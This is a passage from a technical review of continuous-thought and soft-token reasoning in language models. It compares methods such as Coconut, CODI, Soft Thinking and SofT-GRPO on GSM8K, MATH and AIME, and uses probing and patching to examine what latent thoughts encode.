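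This is what we would expect if errors build up, because writing an unimportant word does nothing to correct a number. But the training loss covers the written tokens and not the continuous thoughts, so writing a number also gives the model a direct target for it, which could also explain the result. VITAL can't separate the two effects. LOTUS suggests that the target matters more, since it has targets for its latent positions, writes no reasoning tokens and still nearly matches text chain-of-thought.

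On Llama-3.2-3B, VITAL scored 52.2% on GSM8K, compared with 36.7% for Coconut, 47.2% for CODI and 55.4% for text chain-of-thought. VITAL's gap to text looks small partly because this text baseline is weak, about 16 points below Fan and colleagues' baseline at the same model size.

VITAL also did well on competition problems after training on MATH. The Qwen3-1.7B version solved 26.2% of MATH-500 without reinforcement learning and 34.8% with it. The fine-tuned text model, which had no reinforcement learning, solved 35.0%. It used an average of 302.7 tokens, while VITAL with reinforcement learning used 136.5 tokens and thoughts.

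## Do continuous thoughts hold the intermediate numbers, and does the model use them?

VITAL does better when it writes down the important numbers, so continuous thoughts may not keep those numbers in a usable form. Researchers can check what a thought contains with the logit lens, which uses the model's output layer to read off the tokens closest to it. To test whether the answer depends on the thoughts, they can use patching, which overwrites a thought with one from a different problem to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They can also corrupt or remove the thoughts and measure how far accuracy falls.

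### Finding the numbers

The clearest example is a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B. In one test problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3+5=8, 8\*2=16 and 8+16=24. Decoding the model's six thoughts through the output layer gives 8 for the third and 16 for the fifth. The two intermediate values appeared in the same positions across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10.

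Patching confirmed that the model uses these values. Accuracy stayed the same when the third or fifth thought was replaced with an average of thoughts from problems with the same intermediate value, but fell noticeably when the average came from problems with different values. Neither replacement mattered at the other positions. Patching a different value into the fifth thought sometimes produced the answer that follows from that value, far more often than patching in a random vector did. But the model usually didn't switch to that answer, perhaps because the question still implied the original one.

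A further test averaged away the numbers in the question so that the model could not use them to work out the answer. Accuracy dropped from 55% to almost zero, and restoring the original thoughts brought it back to about 20%. Thoughts from other problems worked equally well if they had the same intermediate values. The stored values are therefore enough to answer some problems, but well under half of those the model normally solves.

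GSM8K problems are less uniform. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, automated the search for worked solutions in Coconut and CODI models. Their program takes the ten most probable tokens at each latent position and works backwards from the correct answer, searching for the numbers that produce it, then for the numbers that produce those. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens read from Coconut's thoughts include 30, 40 and 70, in that order, the results of the three steps.

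Depending on the model, the program found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those answered wrongly. It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, so the matches don't come only from searching through many tokens. The program could also take numbers directly from the question. When it can't, the rate for CODI on GPT-2 falls from 71% to 8%, because CODI's thoughts usually hold the results of calculations but not the numbers given in the question. This need not be a weakness, since the model can still attend to the question.

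Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the values in the thoughts changed as the arithmetic required. For Coconut on GPT-2, the reconstructed solution passed all three checks at every step in 67% of correctly answered problems. Switching to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered Coconut's rate of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's rate changed by no more than 8. The larger model raised Coconut's accuracy only from 33.1% to 35.7%, which makes sense if Coconut's thoughts hold fewer useful numbers in that model.

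### Readable numbers in models without continuous thoughts

A number can be readable at a thought's position even if the continuous thoughts didn't calculate it. Aswal and colleagues also used arithmetic to test their control model, which replaces the fed-back hidden states with fixed, learned tokens. On GPT-2, correct intermediate results were readable at these positions more often than in CODI's thoughts, yet the control solved only 26.4% of GSM8K, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Some of the same patterns appeared when the researchers inserted thought positions into an ordinary text-CoT model that had never trained with them.

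A transformer starts calculating while it reads the question, and any later position can use the results. Finding a number with the logit lens therefore shows that the model computed it somewhere, but not that the model had to feed back hidden states to do so.

With the same curriculum, Coconut scored 9.3 points higher than the control on GPT-2 and 6.4 points higher on the Llama model. These differences are an estimate of how much the feedback contributes, and much of Coconut's accuracy doesn't depend on it.

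Aswal and colleagues then gave the models one question while patching in the thoughts from another. On GPT-2, patching in all the thoughts strongly shifted the output of both Coconut and CODI towards the answer to the question the thoughts came from, while patching in a single thought had only a small effect. On the Llama model, patching in all the thoughts still shifted CODI's output but had a negligible effect on Coconut's. Coconut's thoughts on this model are harder to read, and they also seem to have little influence on the answer.

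*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that setting a single thought to zero changed roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8K answers in several models, and fewer in stronger ones. It also traced how a change at one step affects later steps. In text CoT, each step mainly affects the next, but in Coconut and CODI the influence often skips intermediate steps. In Coconut, it tends to go directly from early thoughts to the last. The thoughts therefore don't seem to form a chain in which each calculation builds on the one before, as written equations do.

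### How accurate are the models without their thoughts?

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports that CODI on Llama-3.2-1B still solves around 30% of GSM8K with no latent steps, and calls this a shortcut, meaning that the model gets answers without the reasoning it is supposed to do.

But Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the same Llama model scores 30.1% when trained only to answer immediately. CODI without its thoughts therefore does about as well as an ordinary model that doesn't reason in steps. With its thoughts it scores 55.6%, so in this comparison the thoughts account for the whole improvement over the no-CoT baseline.

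The removal tests by Aswal and colleagues allow the same comparison for four models. The no-CoT scores here come from Dilgren and Wiegreffe:

| Model | With thoughts | Thoughts removed | No-CoT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 12.1% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 44.6% | 23.5% | 30.1% |

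Without their thoughts, three of the four models do worse than a model trained to answer immediately. They depend on having the thoughts, although part of the drop may occur because they weren't trained for this situation. Coconut on Llama loses 21 points when its thoughts are removed, but patching in a different set hardly changes its output. It may depend on having something in those positions, but not on the particular values.

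CODI on GPT-2 is the exception, scoring 8.8 points above the no-CoT baseline even without its continuous thoughts. That is about a third of its total lead of 25 points. Training on written solutions probably improves CODI's immediate answers, as it does for iCoT. The usual recovered share counts this improvement as an effect of the continuous thoughts, because the no-CoT baseline was not trained on the written steps.

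One variant of Coconut scores higher without its thoughts, probably because it goes back to writing out its steps. Aswal and colleagues trained it by mixing examples from other stages of the curriculum into each stage. Removing the thoughts raised the GPT-2 version's score from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% for text CoT. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* describes a similar variant that writes the remaining steps as text when it gets fewer thoughts. With all its thoughts, that variant scored 41.1% on GPT-2, compared with 34.1% for standard Coconut, so keeping examples from earlier stages can also improve latent reasoning.

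Larger models may depend less on their continuous thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them all with thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%. Transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95% of answers.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the thoughts as faithful records of the reasoning. A linear map could turn them into something close to the hidden states of a written solution, and small edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1% of answers. But the researchers designed these edits to produce a chosen answer, so the changes show that a thought can steer the model, not that it normally does. The transplant results are more informative about ordinary use, and they suggest that the question influences the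 answer more than the thoughts do.

A similar experiment in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Coconut's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written chains lowered text CoT's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. This is weak evidence about arithmetic, because many MMLU questions depend on recalling a fact and the models had learned their reasoning format from logic puzzles.

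### Is strong noise a fair test?

The supervision study also corrupted the reasoning with random noise just before the model gave its answer. For text CoT, the noise went into the last token of the written reasoning. The GSM8K results were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, normal | Llama-3.2-1B, noise | GPT-2, normal | GPT-2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 43.6% | 8.9% |
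| CODI with SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| Text CoT | 61.7% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 0.08% |

With noise, every latent model scores below the no-CoT baseline for its size, which is 30.1% for Llama and 16.8% for GPT-2. The latent models therefore get no more answers right than one would expect from a model that answers immediately. This weakens the conclusion, which seems right at first sight, that text CoT relies completely on its reasoning while Coconut and CODI can partly do without theirs. The study draws that conclusion in a discussion that gives Coconut's normal score on Llama as about 34%.

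The noise was also more than 100 times as large as the thoughts it corrupted. Its standard deviation was 100 in every entry of the vector, so its typical length on GPT-2 was 100 × √768, or about 2,770, while the thoughts have an average length of 24.4. The ratio was about the same on Llama.

Noise this strong must have erased the text CoT model's reasoning and also stopped it from producing a usable answer. A Llama model that lost its written steps but could still read the question should solve perhaps 30% of GSM8K, and this one solved almost none. On ProsQA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, its score fell from 90.6% to 0.4%. Latent models may be less affected simply because they have learned to accept inputs that aren't word embeddings. So the test can't show how much either kind of model normally relies on its reasoning.

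Swapping in thoughts from another problem is a fairer test, because the model could have produced each vector itself. Removing thoughts is harder to interpret, but it doesn't introduce vectors of an unusual size.

### Dependence on thoughts doesn't guarantee accuracy

CoLaR, a latent method with stronger supervision, depends on its thoughts more than Coconut or CODI do. It trains each latent vector to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens in a written solution (five in these tests). With no latent steps, its accuracy falls to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about chance on ProsQA.

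But CoLaR is also the least accurate method in the table. On Llama it scores 25.2% with its thoughts intact, about 5 points below a model trained to answer immediately. Making a model depend on its thoughts doesn't help if those thoughts contain poor reasoning, or if the model loses its ability to answer directly.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* proposes a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces both shortcuts and the number of possibilities the thoughts can represent. The evidence is the number of different answers in 100 random samples per problem. On GPT-2, the stage-mixed Coconut produced an average of 15.8 and CoLaR only 3.2. The other results fit the trade-off less well. SIM-CoT has stronger supervision than CODI but produced slightly more answers, 13.6 versus 13.0. On Llama, CoLaR produced more than CODI, 7.6 versus 6.4.

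Keeping many answers possible in the thoughts also did little for accuracy. The stage-mixed Coconut on GPT-2 gave at least one correct answer in 100 samples for 69.1% of problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 39.4%.

### One model that can answer in three ways

The fairest way to measure what the thoughts add is to train one model to answer immediately, after written steps or after continuous thoughts. All three modes then benefit from the same solutions, and the model has practised answering without thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained such models on GSM8K-Aug. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of reasoning added to the same model's immediate answers:

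| Model | Added by continuous thoughts | Added by written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | −0.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | −2.4 | 17.5 |

Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from its thoughts. The CODI model from the team-recruitment example had the same three modes and gives a more favorable result on Llama-3.2-1B. It scored 36.7% with immediate answers, 41.6% with thoughts and 42.1% with text, so thoughts added 4.9 points and text added 5.4. However, other researchers get roughly 60% with text from the same Llama model.

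Training in three modes may weaken latent reasoning. CODI trailed text by 3.4 points when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate Llama models, but by 19.9 points in the three-mode model. Text accuracy is unlikely to have risen by more than 16 points, so CODI's latent mode probably got worse. We therefore can't tell from the table exactly how much thoughts add in standard CODI. It does show that models can learn to get much of the benefit of latent training without using thoughts, and that written steps still add a good deal.

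### Missing values on longer problems

The thoughts hold fewer of the intermediate values as solutions get longer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report how often they could recover a complete solution from GPT-2 models that had answered correctly:

| Steps in the solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 20% |

The five-step figures rest on only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, but the decline is already clear at four steps. Some of the decline comes from the search, which fails if even one number is missing. The search can also miss numbers that take more than one token, and solutions that combine two steps into one. In one case, Coconut seemed to calculate 36+40+46 in a single step, while the reference solution first calculated 36+40.

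Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar decline on a task where every intermediate value is known and the steps must happen in order. The model starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next input and adds 1, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 50. They trained small three-layer CODI models with six thoughts on this task.

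On two-step tasks, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value from the thoughts. They then changed one of the inputs needed to calculate it and patched in thoughts from a run with the original input. Patching in the first thought restored about 80% of the lost accuracy, and the second about 70%. Later thoughts restored none. On three-step tasks, the model formed both intermediate values. On tasks with four or more steps, including one with 31, only the last one or two values were reliably readable.

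The models could still do fairly well on long problems because keeping only the remainder after division by 50 often makes the early steps irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 10 can only leave a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so ten different starting values lead to each result. With a prime such as 41 instead of 50, no multiplication discards information in this way, so the model has to keep track of every step. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly control how much information each step discarded.

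Varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 on the 31-step task did not produce a longer chain of readable values. Standard models also don't seem to use all the thoughts they have. On GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI generally settled on an answer after half to two thirds of their six thoughts, while text CoT needed nearly all its written steps. The length of the chain therefore seems to be limited by what the models have learned to do with their thoughts rather than by how many they have.

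In the three-step problems, the CODI model's thoughts often held both correct intermediate values even when its answer was wrong. On GSM8K, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems, though the thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. Failing to use available values could therefore explain up to about a third of the errors, and less if some of those values played no part in the calculation.

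On short problems, CODI's thoughts store intermediate values and the model uses them. Its lag on longer problems seems to come more from forming too few of these values. Coconut on Llama has a more basic problem, because its thoughts hold fewer recognizable values and replacing the thoughts barely changes the output.

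## Do soft tokens, which stay close to words, avoid the gap?

Coconut's continuous thoughts on Llama seem to hold little that the model can use. Soft tokens should be easier to use because they are mixtures of word embeddings. Without retraining, models with 32 billion parameters reason in soft tokens about as accurately as in text, even on the AIME. But this takes thousands of steps, as it does in text, and many of the mixtures are close to single words.

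### How a model mixes words

A soft token is the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token:

next input = Σ p(k) × e(k)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, p(k) is the probability of token k, and e(k) is its embedding. Suppose that only three words are possible and that each embedding has just two numbers:

| Candidate | Probability | Embedding | Probability × embedding |
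|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.7 | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| "then" | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) |
| "but" | 0.1 | (−4, 2) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The last column adds up to (1.0, 1.0), which is the soft token. It lies inside the triangle formed by the three embeddings. If the model gave "so" a probability of 98% and split the rest equally between the other two words, the soft token would be (1.92, 0.06), almost the same as the embedding of "so".

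A raw hidden state need not lie near any word. In pretraining, the model learns to produce hidden states that give the right scores when multiplied by the output matrix, and it never receives one as input. Small models often use the same matrix for output scores and input embeddings, which makes the two kinds of vector more alike. Models with more than 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices, according to Zhang and colleagues, who tried several kinds of input on QwQ-32B without retraining it:

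| Input at each step | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, as in Coconut | 0.0% |
| Unweighted average of the top five embeddings | 6.7% |
| Soft token | 73.3% |
| Soft token, with a rule for stopping early | 83.3% |

With hidden states as input, the model solved no problems and ran to the 32,768-step limit on every one. The unweighted average, like a soft token, is a mixture of word embeddings, but it failed almost as badly. So it is not enough for the input to stay within the region that the embeddings span. It probably also has to lie close to a word that fits.

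### Soft Thinking and the cold stop

With the stopping rule, Soft Thinking scored slightly higher than text on QwQ-32B and used fewer steps:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Steps per correct AIME solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, sampled | 97.7% | 76.9% | 12,080 |
| Text, always the most likely token | 97.0% | 80.0% | 11,086 |
| Soft Thinking | 98.0% | 83.3% | 10,627 |

The stopping rule, which Zhang and colleagues call cold stop, is there because the model never trained on mixtures and can start repeating itself in a long soft chain. At every step, the program measures the entropy of the model's probabilities:

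H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of one token and higher when several are plausible, as in the three-word example, where it is 0.80. If entropy stays below a threshold (0.2 or less in these tests) for a set number of consecutive steps (128 to 1,024), the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

Cold stop raised the AIME score from 22 problems out of 30 to 25. Without it, soft tokens did worse than both text baselines, so their whole advantage depends on cold stop. The baselines ran without a similar rule, which might have helped them too. Zhang and colleagues also tried up to 16 combinations of threshold and step count and reported the best result. Picking the best combination could by itself produce the lead over sampled text, which is only about two problems.

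### Following the most likely word

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* tested soft tokens on three 32-billion-parameter models, using the program that Zhang and colleagues had released. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, half of them mathematics and the rest science and programming:

| Model | Text, sampled | Text, most likely token | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
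|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 72.13% | 79.55% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% | 83.04% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% | 83.41% |

Plain soft tokens score below sampled text on all three models, while soft tokens with added noise score slightly above it. (The individual benchmark scores with noise average 83.6% for QwQ and 84.6% for Skywork, so the published table contains an error, but the ranking is the same either way.) On AIME 2024, QwQ scored 77.9% with sampled text, 76.7% with plain soft tokens and 79.0% with noise.

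The proposed explanation is that the model follows the most likely word in the mixture and largely ignores the others. The researchers collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ on AIME problems. At steps where the soft token was a real mixture, they ran the model on the whole token, on only its top word, and on only its second word. The predictions after the soft token were nearly identical to those after the top word and very different from those after the second. In another test, they mixed 60% of one word with 40% of another. Signs of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, but the continuation of the 40% word then faded.

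This is evidence against the theory behind Soft Thinking. Zhang and colleagues argue that one run with soft tokens approximates an average over all the chains the model might have written. For that approximation to hold, a 60/40 mixture of two words would have to lead to roughly a 60/40 mixture of the predictions each word would give alone.

Following the top word also removes the randomness of sampling. A text model sometimes finds a better line of reasoning by picking a less likely word, while plain soft thinking keeps reinforcing the model's first preference. The DeepSeek scores fit this explanation well, since plain soft tokens did about as badly as text with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The QwQ scores fit less well, because its text reasoning lost nothing under greedy decoding, yet plain soft tokens still scored 2.6 points lower than greedy text. Some of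 the loss may come from the unfamiliar inputs.

Gumbel noise restores the randomness. The program draws a random number for each candidate word, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, divides the result by a temperature τ, and applies softmax to get new weights. Each word is exactly as likely to get the largest new weight as it is to be picked by ordinary sampling. The temperature controls how much weight the other words keep.

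Suppose the random numbers for "so", "then" and "but" are 0.1, 1.8 and 0.4. "Then" now comes out on top:

| Temperature | "so" | "then" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The tests on the three models used a temperature of 0.5.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. For QwQ on AIME 2024, they report similar scores for sampled text (76.9% and 77.9%) and for soft tokens without a cold stop (73.3% and 76.7%). *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* describes no cold stop, and its reasoning ends when the end marker becomes the most likely token. It also averages 32 runs on each AIME problem. Zhang and colleagues' soft-token scores on the AIME all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which suggests a single run.

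The two papers' results differ most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both give 72.1% for sampled text on AIME 2024, but one reports 76.7% for soft tokens and the other 62.0%. The stopping rule and the choice of the best settings could explain much of this 14.7-point difference. Neither paper shows that soft tokens improve accuracy without one of these.

### Training with soft tokens

Adding noise also makes reinforcement learning easier, because the training program can then calculate the probability of each soft token. Hidden states have no such probability, so *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) applies the reward only to written tokens.

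Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, add bell-shaped noise to the mixed embedding itself. The probability of a soft token then depends on its distance from the embedding without noise. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH and tested it on MATH-500:

| Training | Correct in one try | Correct at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
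| Text | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| Soft tokens | 44.5% | 82.2% |

On MATH-500, soft training improved the one-try score less than text training did, but gave a better score over 32 tries. That advantage arose mainly because text training made the model's attempts less varied and lowered its 32-try score, while soft training left that score almost unchanged. After training on GSM8K instead, the soft-trained model did better on that benchmark by both measures, scoring 77.2% in one try and 97.9% over 32, against 75.9% and 94.1% for the text-trained model.

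All these models wrote ordinary tokens during the test. When the soft-trained model reasoned in soft tokens instead, its MATH-500 scores fell to 43.2% and 80.2%. Butt and colleagues found soft tokens useful for training, but ordinary tokens generally worked best at test time, whichever way a model had trained. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures to add variety during training, and then has the model write ordinary text.

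*SofT-GRPO* keeps the soft tokens at test time. It adds Gumbel noise to the word probabilities, records the noisy scores, and rewards the model for making successful ones more likely. Here are the AIME 2024 results beside text models trained with ordinary GRPO:

| Model | Text, one try | Soft, one try | Text, 32 tries | Soft, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.8% | 32.6% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
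| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 7.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.0% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and all three models, soft tokens lead text by an average of 0.13 points with one try per problem, effectively a tie, and by 2.19 points with 32 tries. Part of the 32-try lead again comes from the variety that the text model lost in training. With a majority vote over 32 answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 75.5% with soft tokens and 70.9% with GRPO-trained text. The original text model, with no further training, averaged 75.4%.

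A third way to add randomness is to sample real words. *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws three words at each step and combines their embeddings. The probability of the combination is the product of the three words' probabilities, and if all three words are the same, the result is an ordinary token. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this method scored 20.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.2% for GRPO-trained text, and 78.0% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1%. With 1,024 tries per problem on AIME 2025, it reached about 55%, compared with about 40% for text.

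These scores are low because Tang and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The same model, trained with GRPO to reason in text, solved 54.0% of AIME 2024 in the SofT-GRPO tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. The short limit favors any method that needs fewer steps. In a comparison without reinforcement learning, increasing the text limit to 5,120 tokens raised text's average score on six benchmarks from 35.8% to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% that the mixtures reached with 4,096.

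HRPO, a method from Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, mixes a sampled word with a soft token. For each entry of the vector, the model learns a number a between 0 and 1:

next input = a × sampled word + √(1 − a²) × i × soft token

The second gate, i, also lies between 0 and 1 and can reduce the soft part further. Training starts with a near 1, so the input is almost entirely a word, and the soft part grows as training goes on. At a = 0.99, its weight is at most 0.14. The single-try results are slightly better than GRPO with text:

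| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, HRPO | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, HRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.1% | 72.0% | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.4% | 84.5% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

Yue and colleagues report no scores for multiple attempts per problem on these benchmarks. For comparison, they also trained the smaller model with other inputs. When given raw hidden states, the model produced nonsense and earned no reward. With soft tokens but no sampled word, it kept up with HRPO for a few hundred updates, then its performance collapsed and recovered slowly.

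### How different are soft tokens from text?

In the most successful training runs, the soft tokens were very close to words. SofT-GRPO used a temperature of 0.1. Even if two words are equally likely and no others are possible, Gumbel noise at that temperature gives one more than ten times the weight of the other about 89% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, that happens only 48% of the time. Training collapsed when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.25, which *SofT-GRPO* attributes to mixtures the model could no longer interpret.

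Soft tokens are closest to text during calculations. In one multiplication example from QwQ-32B, Zhang and colleagues observed that probability was spread over several words while the model was choosing an approach, but fell almost entirely on one token during exact arithmetic. The model was in effect still writing the numbers down, so good results with soft tokens don't show that it could do the arithmetic in vectors that don't resemble words.

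Most soft chains are also about as long as written ones. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 11,040 steps after SofT-GRPO, compared with 8,928 for text after GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 8,036 and 7,796. Coconut and CODI use only six steps. The success of soft tokens could therefore come from the longer chain as much as from inputs that stay close to words.

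Llama-3.2-3B is an exception, averaging 712 steps across the five benchmarks after SofT-GRPO, compared with 5,254 for GRPO-trained text and 2,837 for the original text model. Its average accuracy was about the same as that of GRPO-trained text. On MATH-500, it scored 47.2% with 633 steps, while GRPO-trained text scored 48.3% with 3,335. This is the best evidence here that soft tokens can shorten a chain with little loss of accuracy, though the two DeepSeek models showed no similar reduction compared with GRPO-trained text.

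## Does pretraining on text put continuous thoughts at a disadvantage?

Hidden states, unlike soft tokens, are unfamiliar to a pretrained model as input. Most continuous-thought models are pretrained on up to trillions of tokens of text, then get only a short fine-tuning run to learn to use hidden states. Pretraining could therefore cause the gap on mathematics in either of two ways.

Pretraining on text could put continuous thoughts at a disadvantage in two ways. The simpler explanation is that the model handles hidden states poorly because it never received them as inputs in pretraining. It may also have learned to reason specifically in written form. Textbooks and web pages contain many worked derivations, so a model learns which line of working tends to follow which, and this skill may not carry over to vectors.

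Hao and colleagues suggested that extensive text pretraining might explain Coconut's small gains on larger models. They expect that for continuous thoughts to outperform text chain-of-thought in general, research on pretraining in latent space will be needed.

If continuous-thought models lag because hidden states are unfamiliar inputs, they should fail when first given hidden states and recover once fine-tuning has made those inputs familiar. If they lag because their reasoning skill is tied to writing, the gap should persist after fine-tuning and grow with the amount of text in pretraining. Under either explanation, the gap should shrink for models that practice latent reasoning during pretraining.

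### Hidden states before any retraining

When first given hidden states as input, QwQ-32B solved no AIME problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B produced nonsense. But almost any theory predicts that a model will fail at something it was never trained to do, and QwQ-32B did almost as badly with an unweighted average of familiar word embeddings.

Failure before fine-tuning is also weak evidence about a gap that remains afterward. Once fine-tuned, GPT-2 with continuous thoughts was about twice as accurate as the no-CoT baseline. Unfamiliar inputs could still explain the remaining gap if fine-tuning only partly solves the problem, but we can't infer that from the early failures.

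### Does the gap grow with the amount of text?

Token counts for common models allow a rough check. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, list how much text several of them saw in pretraining. Here are their figures beside the gaps that Wei and colleagues measured for CODI on GSM8K:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | CODI's gap to text CoT |
|---|---|---|
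| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 trillion | 5.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 trillion | 10.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 trillion | 10.6 points |

The gap nearly doubles between the first two models, which were trained on the same amount of text, and stays level when the amount rises by two thirds. The amount of text therefore can't explain why the gap widens within the Llama family. A larger model may learn more from the same text, so pretraining could still explain the widening, but any theory in which text reasoning improves with size predicts the same trend.

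A comparison at equal size fits the pretraining explanation better. Qwen2.5-3B saw 18 trillion tokens, twice as many as Llama-3.2-3B. On the Llama model, LOTUS trails text chain-of-thought by 1.5 points and recovers 95% of text's gain over no-CoT. On the Qwen model, *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.7% for LOTUS, 74.8% for text and 27.6% for no-CoT, so LOTUS trails by 8.1 points and recovers 83% of the gain. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides the amount of text, and the original LOTUS settings may suit Llama better.

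The choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, CODI's recovered share was 31% and KaVa's was 81%. Both methods started from the same pretrained network, so pretraining alone can't explain CODI's lower share.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain copies of one model on different amounts of written mathematics, then convert each to continuous thoughts. These comparisons instead vary the total amount of text, and the share of mathematics in it varies in unknown ways.

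### Models that never learned from text

Another approach is to leave out text pretraining. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) applied Coconut's training to pretrained models and to small models with random initial weights. The pretrained models solved ProsQA, the path-finding puzzle, and the randomly initialized models solved a simplified version with a vocabulary of 40 symbols.

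| Model | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models didn't need their continuous thoughts. The final answer was already the most prominent concept in the first thought and stayed so throughout, which suggests that these models found the answer in a single pass and then copied it forward. The models trained from scratch used their thoughts to represent several possible next steps at once.

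Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace part of the difference to next-token prediction. In pretrained models, the probabilities narrow sharply to one token in the last layers, which is where Coconut takes its thoughts from. The narrowing is much weaker in models trained from scratch.

This is the most direct evidence that text pretraining changes how a model uses continuous thoughts, but it is hard to apply to mathematics. The pretrained models were more accurate, so pretraining did not hurt their scores. The two groups also solved different versions of the puzzle. And pretrained models depend on their thoughts on GSM8K, where Coconut's and CODI's scores fell by between 16 and 28 points when Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts.

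Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained small ordinary and looped transformers from scratch to do arithmetic without writing out steps. Each problem is a nested expression such as (a × b) + c, and the answer is the remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model looped four times scored 92.2%, while a three-layer model without looping scored 11.0%. An ordinary transformer with 12 separate layers, which does about as much computation as the looped model, scored 34.8%.

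A small network can therefore learn to do fairly long exact calculations in its hidden states if it trains on nothing else. The experiment shows that loops and practice help, but it has no text-pretrained model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether pretraining on text hurts.

### Huginn: extra computation from the start

The main test of the pretraining explanation comes from models that repeat computation in their hidden states throughout pretraining. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 800 billion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on code and mathematics. It handles each token in three parts:

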